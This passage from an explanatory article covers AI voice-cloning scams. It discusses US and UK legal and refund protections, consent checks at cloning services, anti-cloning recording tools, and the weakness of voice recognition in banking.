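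The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, bans posing as a government body or a business. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, describes scammers who impersonated a sheriff, which is the kind of conduct the rule covers. The rule doesn't cover a scammer who poses as somebody's daughter. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending it to impersonation of individuals, but the proposal has no legal force until the agency adopts it. Victims can't sue under the rule themselves, so they depend on the FTC to bring a case.

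Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026) reports that the AI Fraud Accountability Act, introduced in Congress earlier that year, would create a federal framework for digital impersonation fraud.

### Getting the money back

In the United States, a refund depends largely on who sent the money. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects customers when a thief takes money from their account without permission. If a cloned voice convinces the father that his daughter is in danger and he makes the transfer himself, his bank generally doesn't have to refund him.

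People who send money abroad through companies such as Western Union normally have the right to cancel within 30 minutes of paying, as long as nobody has collected the money or received it in an account. A scammer can outlast that deadline by keeping the victim on the phone.

British customers have much better protection. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending money to another UK account. According to UK Finance, the rule covers payments of up to £85,000, and the customer must claim within 13 months. In the first year, banks refunded 88% of the losses that the rule covered.

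A bank can deduct up to £100 from each claim and can refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent. Neither rule applies if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam. If the father sent £5,000 to a UK account, he would probably get at least £4,900 back. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop suspicious payments.

The rule wouldn't have covered cash sent to Mexico, as in Del Mastro's case. It also excludes international bank transfers, where reported losses rose 40% in 2025 to £69.6 million. The teacher gets nothing in either country, because refund rules compensate people for lost money, not for the use of their voices.

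### What cloning services check

A cloning service could prevent some of these calls by checking that the speaker has agreed. In a March 2025 Consumer Reports test of six products, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let researchers clone a voice from public recordings after only ticking a box to say they had the right to. Descript and Resemble AI had made copying without consent harder.

A tick box lets the company show later that the user made a promise, but it won't stop anyone willing to lie. A stronger check is to have the speaker read a new sentence aloud and compare that recording with the uploaded sample. This makes it harder to clone someone else's voice from an old video, but it is less convenient for people with legitimate reasons to use old recordings, such as patients who have lost their speech.

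In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked voice-cloning companies whether they had safeguards beyond users' promises. According to Biometric Update, Consumer Reports had recommended that companies check users' identities and automatically detect phrases common in scams. Detection could catch a scammer's script about a kidnapping, but it could also block a novelist's audiobook with a similar scene. Scammers can avoid a company's checks altogether by running freely available software on their own computers.

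### Recordings that resist cloning

Researchers have tried to protect voices by slightly altering recordings before anyone posts them. People can still understand the speech, but a cloning system produces a poor copy. In 2023 researchers at Washington University in St. Louis reported that their tool, AntiFake, protected recordings more than 95% of the time against five speech generators. The FTC later gave a related project a prize in its voice cloning competition.

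*De-AntiFake* (2025) tested several such protections against attackers who try to remove them, and found that much of the protection could fail. A treated recording may still stop a careless scammer, but it is not guaranteed to stop a determined one or to work against cloning systems that appear after the recording is online.

The treatment also protects only the recordings it is applied to. The teacher could treat next week's lesson, but scammers could still clone her voice from last year's, or from a wedding video posted by a cousin. Tom's Guide suggests checking which recordings are public and removing old ones. This is worth doing for unused accounts, but a clone needs so little audio that she couldn't realistically remove every usable clip of herself.

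### Voice recognition as a bank password

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice, usually along with other checks. If a cloned voice passes, the scammer doesn't need to deceive a relative.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice, along with his date of birth, to get into his Lloyds Bank account. A BBC reporter later did the same at two other British banks. These tests show that such an attack is possible, but they don't measure how often thieves succeed.

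UK Finance still calls voice recognition an effective way to prevent telephone banking fraud. Losses from this fraud fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million. But UK Finance also says fewer people use telephone banking, so the fall can't show how well the software resists cloned voices.

A voice can still be useful as one of several checks, but it makes a bad password because people reveal it whenever they speak in public and can't change it once it's copied. The teacher, who has hours of lessons online, should ask her bank to turn off voice recognition or always require a second check, such as approval in its app.

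If a clone fools her bank, she is usually entitled to a refund in either country, because she never authorized the payment. If a scammer uses the same clone to trick her American father into sending money himself, he usually has no right to a refund.
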